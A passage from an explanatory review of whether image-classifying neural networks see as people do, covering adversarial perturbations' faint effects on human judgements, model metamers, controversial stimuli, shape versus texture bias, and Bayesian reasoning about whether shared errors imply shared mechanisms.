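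| Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same object pushed towards a third category, such as "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over all sizes of perturbation. In the first experiment, a perturbation might have made a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. In the second, people might have chosen the picture that looked more distorted. The third experiment rules out both explanations. People had to choose the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others, and their choices from the same pair changed with the question.

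In the third experiment, people shown perturbations of only 2 levels made the predicted choice 52% of the time, against a chance level of 50%. A network that had not been used to compute the perturbations made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time. The network's preferences only roughly predicted which pictures would sway people, with rank correlations between 0.13 and 0.29 across pictures.

These numbers are small, but they show that the perturbations influenced a comparison without changing what people thought was in the picture. A change of 2 levels is too faint to make an omelette look like a cat, and people who had to name single pictures made few errors even at 16 levels.

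Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019) had looked for such an influence earlier in a brain-imaging study, *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*. They scanned 14 people viewing 48 pictures of faces and objects, some perturbed so that VGG19 labelled them "gibbon". Participants pressed a button whenever a picture was in the same category, animate or inanimate, as the one before. They were right 97.5% of the time with clean pictures, 97.7% and 96.6% with two kinds of adversarial perturbation, and 99.2% with random noise.

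The task was poorly suited to detecting small effects, because telling a face from an object is easy and a face pushed towards "gibbon" is still animate. Han and colleagues also compared brain activity with activity in VGG19. They found a weak relation between which pictures produced similar activity in the brain and which did so in the network, but only when people had seen adversarial pictures. They conclude that the visual cortex may register these perturbations without any effect on what people perceive. But this relation is hard to interpret, because the brain's response to clean pictures showed no significant relation to the network's response to those same pictures.

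### CNNs against self-attention

Veerabadran and colleagues also compared a CNN with a network built on self-attention, the central operation of a ViT. The two had the same training data and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. People chose in the predicted direction 51.5% of the time for the CNN's perturbations and 52.5% for the self-attention network's, a difference that could be due to chance.

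When people saw one picture from each network side by side, they more often judged the self-attention network's picture to be more like the target category, by 10 to 13 percentage points. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that this kind of network represents images more the way people do, partly because it relies more on shape. But the self-attention network's perturbations also contained stronger edges, and people slightly tended to choose the picture whose perturbation had more edges.

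People may therefore have picked whichever picture had more visible structure. An experiment could test this by asking people which version looks more like some unrelated category. If they still chose the self-attention network's picture, its cat-like qualities could not be the reason. It is safer to conclude that neither design is necessary for the effect, since both kinds of perturbation swayed people. This is evidence against explaining the effect by the CNN's loose resemblance to the anatomy of the visual cortex.

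### Attacks on adversarially trained networks

In adversarial training, a program searches for the small perturbation of each training picture that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the perturbed picture. After many rounds, small perturbations rarely change the network's answer, so an attacker needs larger ones.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, asked what those larger perturbations do to people. They used ResNet50, a CNN, in its standard form and in three adversarially trained forms. They measured the size of a perturbation *δ* by its length:

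|*δ*| = √(*δ*<sub>1</sub>² + *δ*<sub>2</sub>² + … )

The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 150,528 pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random changes of up to 30 don't stop people from recognizing an object. A perturbation of length 30 changes each value by about 20 levels out of 255 if it is spread evenly. If it is limited to a tenth of the values, it can change each of those by about 62 levels, which is enough to draw visible shapes.

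People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine categories, such as dog, frog and crab. They almost always still reported the original animal when the picture had been altered by a perturbation of length 30 from the standard network. When the perturbation was the same length but came from a network trained to resist attacks of length 3, about 90% of their answers differed from the original category. Showing the pictures for up to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

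The attack could also steer people toward a chosen category. When Gaziv and colleagues targeted a particular category, people reported it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% if they had answered at random. The researchers also tried blending in a real photograph from the target category until the change was the same size, and this had no effect. So the changes computed with the network affect people far more than their size suggests.

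Blending uses the limited amount of change inefficiently, however, because much of it goes into reproducing the background of the second photograph. An illustrator's sketch of a frog over the dog, made within the same limit, would be a stronger comparison. The network's image might still mislead people more, but by a smaller margin.

Images altered using the standard network had almost no effect on people, which seems to conflict with the results of Elsayed and colleagues and of Veerabadran and colleagues. The tasks probably explain the difference. Gaziv and colleagues left the correct answer among the nine options and did not interrupt people's processing, so people would choose "dog" nearly every time they clearly saw one. The other two experiments removed the right answer, cancelled it out or made it hard to see.

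People were also less sensitive than networks. Disrupting their answers took a perturbation about twice as large as disrupting those of a second copy of the adversarially trained ResNet50. Gaziv and colleagues leave open which changes affect everyone and which affect only some people. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, a 2025 paper, uses images on the borders between a network's categories to study such differences between people.

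### When the right label stops being right

If an attack changes what people see in a picture, a network's "wrong" label may be correct for the altered picture. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked how often this happens in CIFAR-10, a standard test with 10,000 tiny photographs in ten categories. Their adversarially trained CNN, the most resistant on this test at the time, correctly labelled 73.71% of the pictures under attacks that changed no pixel value by more than 8 levels.

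Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to label the 2,629 attacked pictures that the network had got wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. They counted the other 727 as invalid because the original label no longer seemed to fit. For about 280 of these (39%), most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these pictures deceptive. Some of them clearly show something other than what the original label names.

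If people labelled all the remaining pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked set would be about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that networks will level off at roughly the same accuracy, however large they become. A network can't be expected to score 100% when some of the pictures no longer match their labels.

The number of invalid pictures is less certain than it looks. An overall accuracy of 90% implies that the three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked pictures correctly. They did about 25% better on the clean versions, so they must have misread more than a tenth of those too. The photographs were already hard, and the network had misread about 630 pictures in the full set without any attack. The raters also saw each attacked picture before its clean version, which may have helped them label the clean one. Testing a separate group on only the clean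 pictures would show how many mistakes the attack caused.

### Faint evidence or a new picture?

On one interpretation of these experiments, photographs contain faint patterns that correlate with certain categories, and networks rely on these patterns heavily while people rely on them slightly. This would explain why an attack that alters only those patterns can change a network's answer but barely influence a person's. Veerabadran and colleagues favour this interpretation. They attribute the shared bias to subtle regularities in natural images, spanning many pixels, that both people and networks have learned.

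The other reading is that a strong enough attack adds visible features of the other category to the image. People who then report a frog are not making an error, because the image now has frog-like features.

An invented example shows how both could be true. Suppose an observer decides whether an image shows a dog or a cat by adding two scores, one for the animal's shape and one for faint detail. Positive scores favor "dog" and negative scores favor "cat". A photograph of a dog scores 1 on each. One attack lowers the faint-detail score to −3 with only tiny changes to the pixels. Another redraws the shape, lowering its score to −2.

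| Observer | Weight on shape | Weight on faint detail | Untouched dog | Faint detail attacked | Shape attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Adversarially trained network | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 | −1.7 |
| Person | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.8 | −1.85 |

The small attack changes the standard network's answer to "cat" but lowers the person's score only from 1 to 0.8. That drop wouldn't show up in an ordinary naming task, but it could sway a person's choice between two versions of the same dog. Adversarial training shifts the network's weights towards shape, so an attack on the trained network has to change the animal's shape, which also misleads the person.

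The readings imply different results when people have time to look. If the attack alters only faint evidence, people should still name the original object, and the influence should appear only in close comparisons. Veerabadran and colleagues found this pattern, and an effect at 2 levels is hard to explain by painting. If the attack paints the target into the image, extra time should not help people see the original, and the perturbation should produce the target even without a photograph underneath. Gaziv and colleagues found little change with longer viewing. When the images were made from random noise, people still reported the target category 70% of the time, although for some categories the pictures were often unconvincing.

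The two are not sharply distinct. In the side-by-side comparison of the two network designs, people tended to favour perturbations with stronger edges, so even a weak attack may work partly by adding very faint outlines. Veerabadran and colleagues also did not directly test whether the bias comes from regularities in photographs. One way to test this would be to train a network on photographs in which an artificial faint texture always accompanies cats. Its perturbations would presumably use that texture, which should not suggest a cat to people who have never seen the training set.

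A study from March 2026 helps to explain why attacks on standard networks look like noise while attacks on resistant ones can look like animals. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from pictures of random noise and adjusted each one until a network gave it a chosen label with over 90% confidence. They then measured in how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied:

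*d* = (Σ*λ*<sub>i</sub>)² / Σ*λ*<sub>i</sub>²

Here *λ*<sub>i</sub> is the variance in direction *i*, so pictures that vary equally in three directions and in no others give *d* = 3. Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one category gave a *d* of about 10. The pictures that a standard CNN accepted gave about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, and looked like noise. The pictures that the most attack-resistant of 18 networks accepted gave about 250, and in a few categories they contained recognizable dogs, deer and horses.

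The same was true of CLIP's image encoder, a ViT trained to match pictures with captions. The pictures it matched to "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible directions, and so did those it matched to a string of random letters. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks classify far more images as examples of a category than people do, and that attacks will keep working until this changes.

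Their comparison with people is looser than the figures suggest. They tested no people and used collections of photographs to represent everything a person would accept as a cat. But people still recognize a cat under light noise, and noise varies in every direction, so the set of pictures people accept is also much larger than the set of photographs. The high figures for networks also result partly from starting with random noise, which already varies in nearly every direction. If a tiny change is enough to make a network accept the noise, the resulting images will vary almost as much.

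The experiment shows that a small change to almost any patch of noise is enough to make a standard network confidently label it "cat", even though the change adds nothing that looks like a cat. An attack on such a network doesn't have to add a recognizable second object to the image, so such an object is unlikely to explain the few percentage points by which the attack sways people.

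## Where do networks make errors that people do not?

Some networks identify objects in images that look like noise to people. Others give confident, conflicting labels to images that people mostly agree about. Recent networks rely on shape more than older ones did, but the other differences remain.

Classic illusions are poorly suited to finding errors that only networks make. Psychologists collected these figures because people misjudge them, and the illusions in the toolbox by Biscione and colleagues come from that literature. Suppose that people misjudge 20 out of 1,000 figures and a network misjudges 200, including 15 of the 20. The network then makes the human error on 75% of the 20 famous figures, but people share only 7.5% of its 200 errors. Control images can reveal some of the other 185 errors, but researchers design the controls around the same 20 figures. To find the rest, they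 have to choose images based on how networks respond to them.

### Images that a network treats as the same

A network discards information as it processes an image. If a layer recorded only average brightness, for example, a photograph of a dog and a plain grey card could produce the same activity, and no later layer could tell them apart. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether real networks discard the same information as people. They used model metamers, artificial images that produce nearly the same activity in a chosen layer as a natural image does. A program makes one as follows:

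1. It runs a photograph through the network and records the activity *A* in the chosen layer.
2. It runs an image of random noise through the network and records the activity *A′* in the same layer.
3. It calculates how a change to each pixel of the noise would affect the mismatch, |*A* − *A′*| / |*A*|.
4. It shifts the pixels slightly to reduce the mismatch, leaving the network's weights alone.
5. It repeats this with the altered image, 24,000 times in all.

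In a network that only passes activity forward, two images that produce the same activity in one layer also produce the same activity in every later layer, including the output. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and the activity for the two matched much more closely than it did for random pairs of images.

People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose from 16 categories. Metamers from most networks' early layers closely resembled the photographs, and people could recognize them. People did little better than chance (about 6%) on metamers from the last layers of ten standard networks, and their errors showed no reliable pattern. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for HMAX, the model that misjudges Müller-Lyer lines in the same direction as people.

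Because the search for metamers starts from noise, it may favor images that resemble noise, so the experiment can't show what most of a network's metamers look like. But even one unrecognizable metamer shows that the network has discarded information people need to recognize the image. When Feather and colleagues changed the search to favor smooth images, people recognized more of the metamers, but still far fewer than the original photographs.

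Like people, other networks failed to recognize most late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet50. Across 219 layers, the metamers that were hard for people to recognize were largely the same ones that were hard for other networks. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from quirks of each network rather than a general difference between networks and people. Individual people might have such quirks too, but nobody can compute a metamer for a human brain to check. Feather and colleagues doubt that the quirks are unavoidable, because some changes to training and design reduced them.

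Adversarial training, one of those changes, made metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognize, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. Late-layer metamers were still harder to recognize than photographs, even though people can sometimes pick the correct category out of 16 for a badly distorted image.

Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks better did not reliably produce metamers that people recognized more often (the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant). Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted attacks equally well, but people recognized the metamers of one much more often. That version smoothed its feature maps before shrinking them, which prevents fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns.

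If the mismatch comes from the quirks of single networks, an image that matches several networks at once should avoid much of it. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) made such images in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Late-layer metamers from single networks were unrecognizable to other networks, but those that matched four CNNs together were recognizable. Matching four ordinary transformers did not have this effect. The transformers may all discard similar information, or the search for matching images may work less well on them. The result still needs testing on people.

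### Images that make two networks disagree

A controversial stimulus is an image that two networks confidently label differently. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, started with noise and adjusted the pixels to increase a score. In its simplest form, the score is

*c* = min( P<sub>A</sub>(cat), P<sub>B</sub>(horse) )

Here P<sub>A</sub>(cat) is the probability that network A gives to "cat", and P<sub>B</sub>(horse) is the probability that network B gives to "horse". If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.8. If both networks favour "cat" and B gives "horse" only 0.05, the score is 0.05.

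The two networks can't both be right, so any human answer counts against at least one of them. Ordinary photographs rarely separate two accurate networks, because both give the right label. With this method, researchers also don't have to assume, as they usually do with adversarial images, that the perturbation hasn't changed the correct label.

Golan and colleagues tested nine models on handwritten digits and seven on CIFAR-10 photographs, with 30 and 60 people. The participants rated how likely it was that each of ten categories was present. The table shows how closely some of the models' answers correlated with an average person's ratings:

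| Task | Model | Ordinary images | Controversial images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Reconstructs the image as each digit | 0.779 | 0.671 | 0.699 |
| Digits | Best adversarially trained network | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.623 |
| Digits | Standard small CNN | 0.919 | 0.434 | 0.516 |
| Photographs | Classifies and estimates how probable an image is | 0.827 | 0.351 | 0.434 |
| Photographs | Best adversarially trained network | 0.696 | 0.340 | 0.387 |
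| Photographs | VGG-16 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.302 |
| Photographs | Wide-ResNet | 0.795 | 0.162 | 0.268 |

VGG-16 predicted people's responses best on ordinary photographs but ranked near the bottom on controversial ones, so testing only ordinary photographs would have led researchers to pick the wrong model.

The best model on each task had learned what its training images look like, rather than only how to tell categories apart. In the photograph task, that model had the same design as the Wide-ResNet, so its better performance is good evidence that the training mattered. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the better model also refined each image before labelling it. On the controversial photographs alone, it did not significantly outperform the adversarially trained networks.

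No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did. In the photograph experiment, Golan and colleagues told participants that every image contained hints of at least one object, although many looked meaningless. This may have encouraged guessing, which would lower every model's score. But guessing would also have made it harder to predict a person's ratings from other people's average, which still predicted them better than any model did.

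These networks were small, and much of the disagreement was about whether an image contained an object at all. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) updated the method in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. Their program searched through the inputs of an image generator instead of adjusting pixels, so every image contained something like an object. They tested two CNNs and two transformers, all adversarially trained on ImageNet. One might expect such networks to agree with people, because perturbations made with networks of this kind can change what people report seeing. For each of 1,008 images, ten people chose between the two labels the networks had given.

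The four networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice among the other participants matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' scores had to average 50% because each human answer agreed with exactly one of the two networks, so that average does not show that they failed completely.

None of the four networks did clearly better than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who shared one network's category preferences, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. In the real experiment, all four scored near 50%, even on images that all ten people labelled the same way.

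Networks that played no part in making an image give a fairer estimate of agreement, because the design doesn't fix their scores. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 more adversarially trained networks on the same images:

| Comparison | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Chance | 50% |
| One network with another | 67.2% |
| A network with a person | 67.3% |
| One person with another | 81.3% |

The networks' agreement with people was a little over halfway between chance and the level of agreement among people. The networks agreed with one another no more than they agreed with people, which fits the finding by Feather and colleagues that many of a network's errors are specific to that network. Networks that were more resistant to adversarial attacks did not agree with people significantly more. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a network's answers only for images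 close to its training photographs, and these images are less similar to those photographs.

This method has the opposite bias to a list of illusions. The program selected images on which networks disagree, so the percentages don't measure how often networks and people differ on everyday photographs. The images are much better for ruling out candidate models. Very different models can look equally consistent with the same experimental data, as the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* explains in announcing a 2026 review.

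Choosing images this way can also reduce the number needed. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) presents a method for finding the small image changes that models differ most in their sensitivity to. An older method needs two distortions for every model, or 128 for 64 models. If each round of testing on people rules out half of the remaining models, the new method needs only about 2 × log<sub>2</sub>(64) = 12 distortions.

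### Texture and shape

Metamers and controversial stimuli reveal errors but don't explain them. One proposed explanation is that networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They counted only answers that named one of the two:

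shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for identifying objects. Its shape bias rose to 81%, so the preference for texture is not built into the network's design.

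Part of the original difference may come from the pictures. The texture filled the background as well as the object, and *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture grew steadily as the background changed from white to the textured original. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) also object that the textures often contained recognizable parts of objects, and that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

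Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time, without setting shape against texture. They smoothed away fine texture, or cut the picture into 9 or 36 pieces and shuffled them. The table shows how much of their original accuracy 20 people and some of the networks kept:

| Observer | Texture smoothed | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
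| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% |
| ViT | 92.1% | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| CLIP's ViT | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

Cutting an image into 36 pieces and shuffling them leaves most of the texture intact, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have performed well. The basic ResNet-50 did not, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies on local shape, such as the parts of an object. But shuffling also creates false edges along every cut, and these may cause errors whether or not a network relies on local shape.

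The two experiments can both be right because they test different things. A network may do well without texture and still follow texture when it conflicts with shape. CLIP's ViT came very close to human accuracy in this test, but it may not have recognized the same pictures that people did.

Larger networks and training with language have also narrowed the gap on pictures whose shape and texture conflict. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported the most human-like balance of shape and texture up to that time. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) notes that joint training on images and text increases shape bias in ViTs but not in CNNs. It also says that the only models known to reach human levels of shape bias were classifiers built from image generators. This fits the success of Golan and colleagues' models that learned what images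 look like.

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) compared CNNs, ViTs and large vision-language models, and found that most still had a weaker shape bias than people. It set the lower limit of the human range at 88%, the average shape bias of children aged four to six. The only networks to reach or come close to that range were ResNet-50s whose training imitated the development of a child's eyesight. One version reached it, and another reached 83% but lost 4.3 percentage points in accuracy.

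A network can contain information about shape and still base its label on texture, so two results from 2026 that seem to conflict can both be true. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image networks still mostly followed texture when it conflicted with shape, and guidance from language shifted them towards shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) used decoders to test whether recent ViTs distinguish an object from its background by shape. Most did, and random textures made no difference for several of them.

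Making a network rely more on shape doesn't necessarily remove its other errors. Feather and colleagues made metamers from networks trained on the repainted photographs, and people found them just as hard to recognize as those from standard networks. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It used pictures altered so heavily that they lost their original texture, though a CNN still labelled them correctly. On these pictures, a ViT with a stronger shape bias kept 8 to 11 percentage points less of its usual accuracy than a second CNN did, even though some edges survived and should have helped the ViT more. This is weaker evidence than the metamers because the pictures were made with a CNN, which may have given the second CNN an advantage.

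## Are shared errors evidence of shared mechanisms?

A shared error is good evidence of a shared mechanism only if the error would be unlikely without one. Many unrelated computations shift a judgement in the direction that people report, so a match in direction is weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger if a network's error also grows, shrinks and reverses in the same way as people's, but this has rarely happened.

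### Four explanations for the same error

Suppose a network judges the line with tails in a Müller-Lyer figure to be the longer one, as people do. At least four explanations could account for this:

| Explanation | Why the network makes the human error | What we would expect if this is right |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism | It carries out the same internal computation as people | Disrupting the same step removes the error in both |
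| Shared task | It solves the same problem as people on similar images, perhaps by a different computation | Changing the training task or images changes the error |
| Human reports | It has learned from its training data what people say about such figures | The error is absent for figures that nobody has described |
| Readout | The error arises when a procedure turns the network's activity into an answer | Another readout of the same activity gives a different answer |

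Human reports are a possible explanation mainly for VLMs. If an error appears only in the late layers of a VLM's language model, it may have little to do with vision. The other explanations can apply to any network, and several can be true at once. For example, a network might have the same task as humans while its readout exaggerates the resulting error.

Whether two systems share a mechanism also depends on how closely their computations must match to count as the same. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes a strict standard, proposed by Craver and Kaplan in 2011, on which a model explains a system only if its parts correspond to the parts of the real mechanism. Cao and Yamins later loosened this standard to allow correspondence at a more abstract level. A looser standard makes a shared mechanism easier to establish but less informative. For example, a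 program that subtracts the surround from a grey patch shares a computation with any visual system that does the same, but we learn almost nothing else about either from this.

### Two clocks

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, set out the reasoning that they find in much of the literature:

1. If a model correlates with human data, then it does what humans do.
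2. This model correlates with human data.
3. Therefore, it does what humans do.

The argument is valid, but we should reject its first premise, that a model does what humans do if it correlates with human data. Many networks match people on ordinary photographs, yet adversarial images show that these networks don't do what humans do. Guest and Martin point out that researchers rarely conclude that a network is not human-like. They treat a success as evidence that it is, and a failure as a reason to adjust the network.

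It is more plausible that a model correlates with human data if it does what humans do. But concluding from the correlation that the model does what humans do is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin compare a clockwork clock with a digital one. Both show the same time, but opening one would teach you nothing about how the other works.

Shared errors are better evidence of a shared mechanism than shared correct answers. Two accurate clocks agree because both follow the true time, even if they have no parts in common, but accuracy can't explain why two clocks are wrong in the same way. Even so, one shared error may not be enough evidence. A simple pendulum clock loses time in a hot room because its rod expands, and a typical quartz clock also loses time in the heat. In a cold room, the pendulum clock gains time while the quartz clock still loses it. Someone who tested them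 only in the heat might wrongly conclude that they work alike.

Scientists seldom intend such arguments as strict deductions, and Guest and Martin themselves don't recommend deductive rules for inductive problems. When a theory predicts a result and the result occurs, the theory becomes more probable. How much more depends on how likely the result would be if the theory were false.

### How much a match should count

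Bayes' rule gives the probability of a shared mechanism after a result *E*:

P(shared | *E*) = P(*E* | shared) × P(shared) / P(*E*)

where P(*E*) is the overall probability of the result, whether or not the mechanism is shared. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose we start with a probability of 0.2 that a network shares the human mechanism for an illusion. We expect it to err in the human direction with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.7 if it doesn't. When it errs in that direction, the probability of a shared mechanism becomes

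(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.74 = 0.24

Now suppose that we test a detailed pattern instead, such as how the strength of the illusion changes over ten fin angles and where it reverses. We expect a match with probability 0.6 if the mechanism is shared and 0.05 if it isn't. A match then gives

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75

Even if the mechanism is shared, a detailed match is less likely than a match in direction. But a detailed match is twelve times as likely with a shared mechanism as without one, while a match in direction is only about 1.3 times as likely. If the network fails the detailed test, the probability of a shared mechanism falls from 0.2 to about 0.1.

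We can divide the remaining 0.8 between the rival explanations. This network has no language, so we can leave out human reports. Each result below starts from the same initial probabilities:

| Explanation | Initial probability | Chance of matching direction | Probability after that match | Chance of matching the detailed pattern | Probability after that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
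| Shared task, different computation | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Readout | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The match in direction makes a readout error less likely, but a shared task is still twice as likely as a shared mechanism, as it was before the test, because both explanations predict the match equally well. Finding more such matches would not change that ratio.

Treating five matches in direction as independent would raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.47. That increase would be too large for related figures, for the reason Kobayashi and Shapiro give.

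The 0.05 chance of a detailed match without a shared mechanism is the hardest number to justify. Researchers can estimate it by testing untrained copies of the network, fixed filters, and networks trained for other tasks. If several of these rival models also reproduce the pattern, the match is much weaker evidence than it seemed.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks six kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, by how well each separates a shared mechanism from its rivals.

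| Evidence | What it helps to rule out | What could still explain the match |
|---|---|---|
| The error goes in the human direction | Very little | Any of the four explanations |
| Retrained copies make the same error | An accident of the starting weights | Any of the four explanations |
| The error disappears on control images | Many readout errors and recalled answers | A shared task |
| Strength and reversals follow the human pattern | Simple rules and most remaining readout errors | A different computation with the same results |
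| Activity in the network and the brain changes in the same way during the illusion | Computations with different intermediate steps | Something else in the pictures that affects both |
| Disrupting the same step removes the error in both | Computations that don't depend on that step | Different ways of carrying out the step |

If an error recurs across copies of a network, that is relatively weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because we learn more about the network from it than about people. The retraining of PredNet showed why recurrence is still worth checking first.

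Removing part of a network, as researchers did with the motion network Dual, shows whether its error depends on that part. To connect the result with human vision, researchers also need cases where the corresponding step is disrupted in people, which brain damage sometimes provides. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) notes that brain damage can selectively impair the perception of motion, colour or faces, but that few studies have asked whether damaging a network produces similar deficits.

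Even a successful ablation shows only that one network needs the ablated part. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) distinguish mechanisms that are sufficient for a task from those that are necessary. In one case study, they found that feedback may be unnecessary for a visual reasoning task that earlier work had suggested required it. Similarly, even if the network that found Kanizsa shapes needs its top-down pathway, other networks may be able to find them without one.

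### The case against brain benchmarks

Brain recordings rank high in the table when researchers make them during the illusion. Most comparisons between networks and brains instead use large collections of photographs, and Bowers and colleagues argue that these comparisons provide little evidence about mechanisms. Researchers in such studies calculate how well a network predicts the brain's responses to all the photographs together. A controlled experiment changes one feature at a time, so it can show which feature produced the match.

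Dujmović, Bowers and others trained a network on photographs with added patches of pixels, whose positions indicated the object's category. They compared the network's responses with those of neurons in the macaque IT cortex using representational similarity analysis. This method measures how far apart the responses to each pair of images are, in the network and in the brain, and correlates the two sets of distances. With the patches in certain positions, the network scored as high as one trained on ordinary photographs, although it relied on patches that the monkeys had no reason to use.

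The demonstration is partly artificial, because the high scores depended on placing the patches so that the distances between them matched those in the monkeys' brains. Ordinary photographs are unlikely to contain such an arrangement, but they do contain natural confounds. For example, objects with similar shapes often have similar textures, so a network that relies on texture may predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape.

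The scores also vary widely with the data. On the Brain-Score benchmark, one network scored 0.783 on one set of recordings from the primary visual cortex, which put it in the top ten, but 0.245 on another set from the same area, which put it outside the top 110. PredNet ranked 177th of 216 networks, even though Bowers and colleagues say it accounts for several psychological findings better than standard networks do.

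Bowers and colleagues want models judged by "severe" tests rather than by high average scores. A model is likely to fail a severe test if, and only if, it is wrong in some relevant respect. The detailed pattern in the invented example is a severe test, because a network without the shared mechanism has only a 5% chance of passing. Bowers and colleagues say that most illusions have been studied too little in networks to support a firm conclusion. Their wider case is based on other failures, such as networks' poor handling of global shape and of the relations between an object's parts.

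### Replies to Bowers and colleagues

Several commentators accept many of these failures but draw different conclusions from them. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, treat networks as a language for stating hypotheses. On this view, the failure of an object classifier trained on ImageNet counts against that classifier, not against every possible network. This is a good defence of research on networks, but it applies equally to successes. If PredNet reproduces an illusion, the result supports a hypothesis about PredNet and similar networks, not a general claim that deep networks see as people do.

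Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) value networks because one framework can cover many psychological phenomena. Schrimpf, who helped develop Brain-Score, and other commentators object that Bowers and colleagues offer no better model and avoid public benchmarks. Summerfield and Thompson (*Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, 2023) propose training networks on problems closer to those vision evolved to solve, such as understanding scenes and preparing actions. Linsley and Serre (*Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, 2023) agree that networks often match human accuracy by using different strategies, and show that this problem worsened as networks grew larger and more accurate.

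In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues reply that they never proposed abandoning networks, and they defend using other models alongside them. Stephen Grossberg's models of early vision, for example, account for many illusions but accept only simple images, so they can't be tested on a benchmark made of photographs. A model may still explain why a grey patch looks lighter on a black background even if it can't recognize objects.

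The commentators Love and Mok see little point in refuting models that everyone knows to be incomplete. They would ask which available model is most probable given the data. Bowers and colleagues reply that the answer depends on the choice of data, and that if the data were psychological findings, models that cannot process photographs would often be the most probable. Both sides can therefore accept Bayes' rule and still favor different models, because they disagree about what a model of vision has to explain. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023) holds that a successful model must predict both observational data and the results of controlled experiments.

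A control can change what a match between networks and people shows. Networks trained to identify faces do worse when the faces are upside down, as people do. But when researchers trained networks on as many birds of one species as human faces, turning the pictures upside down reduced performance about equally for birds and faces. In people, the effect is usually larger for faces, even among experts on another category. Yovel, a commentator in this exchange, suggests that even birdwatchers have more practice with faces. If that is right, it would reconcile the results.

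The other example, gloss perception, is more favourable to networks. Some surfaces look glossier or duller to people than they really are. Storrs and colleagues found in 2021 that networks trained without labels reproduced these human errors, while networks trained with labels did not. This is better evidence than a single success would be, because only one of two rival hypotheses about learning predicted the errors. It favours learning without labels over learning with them, but it doesn't show that people and the successful networks carry out the same computation.

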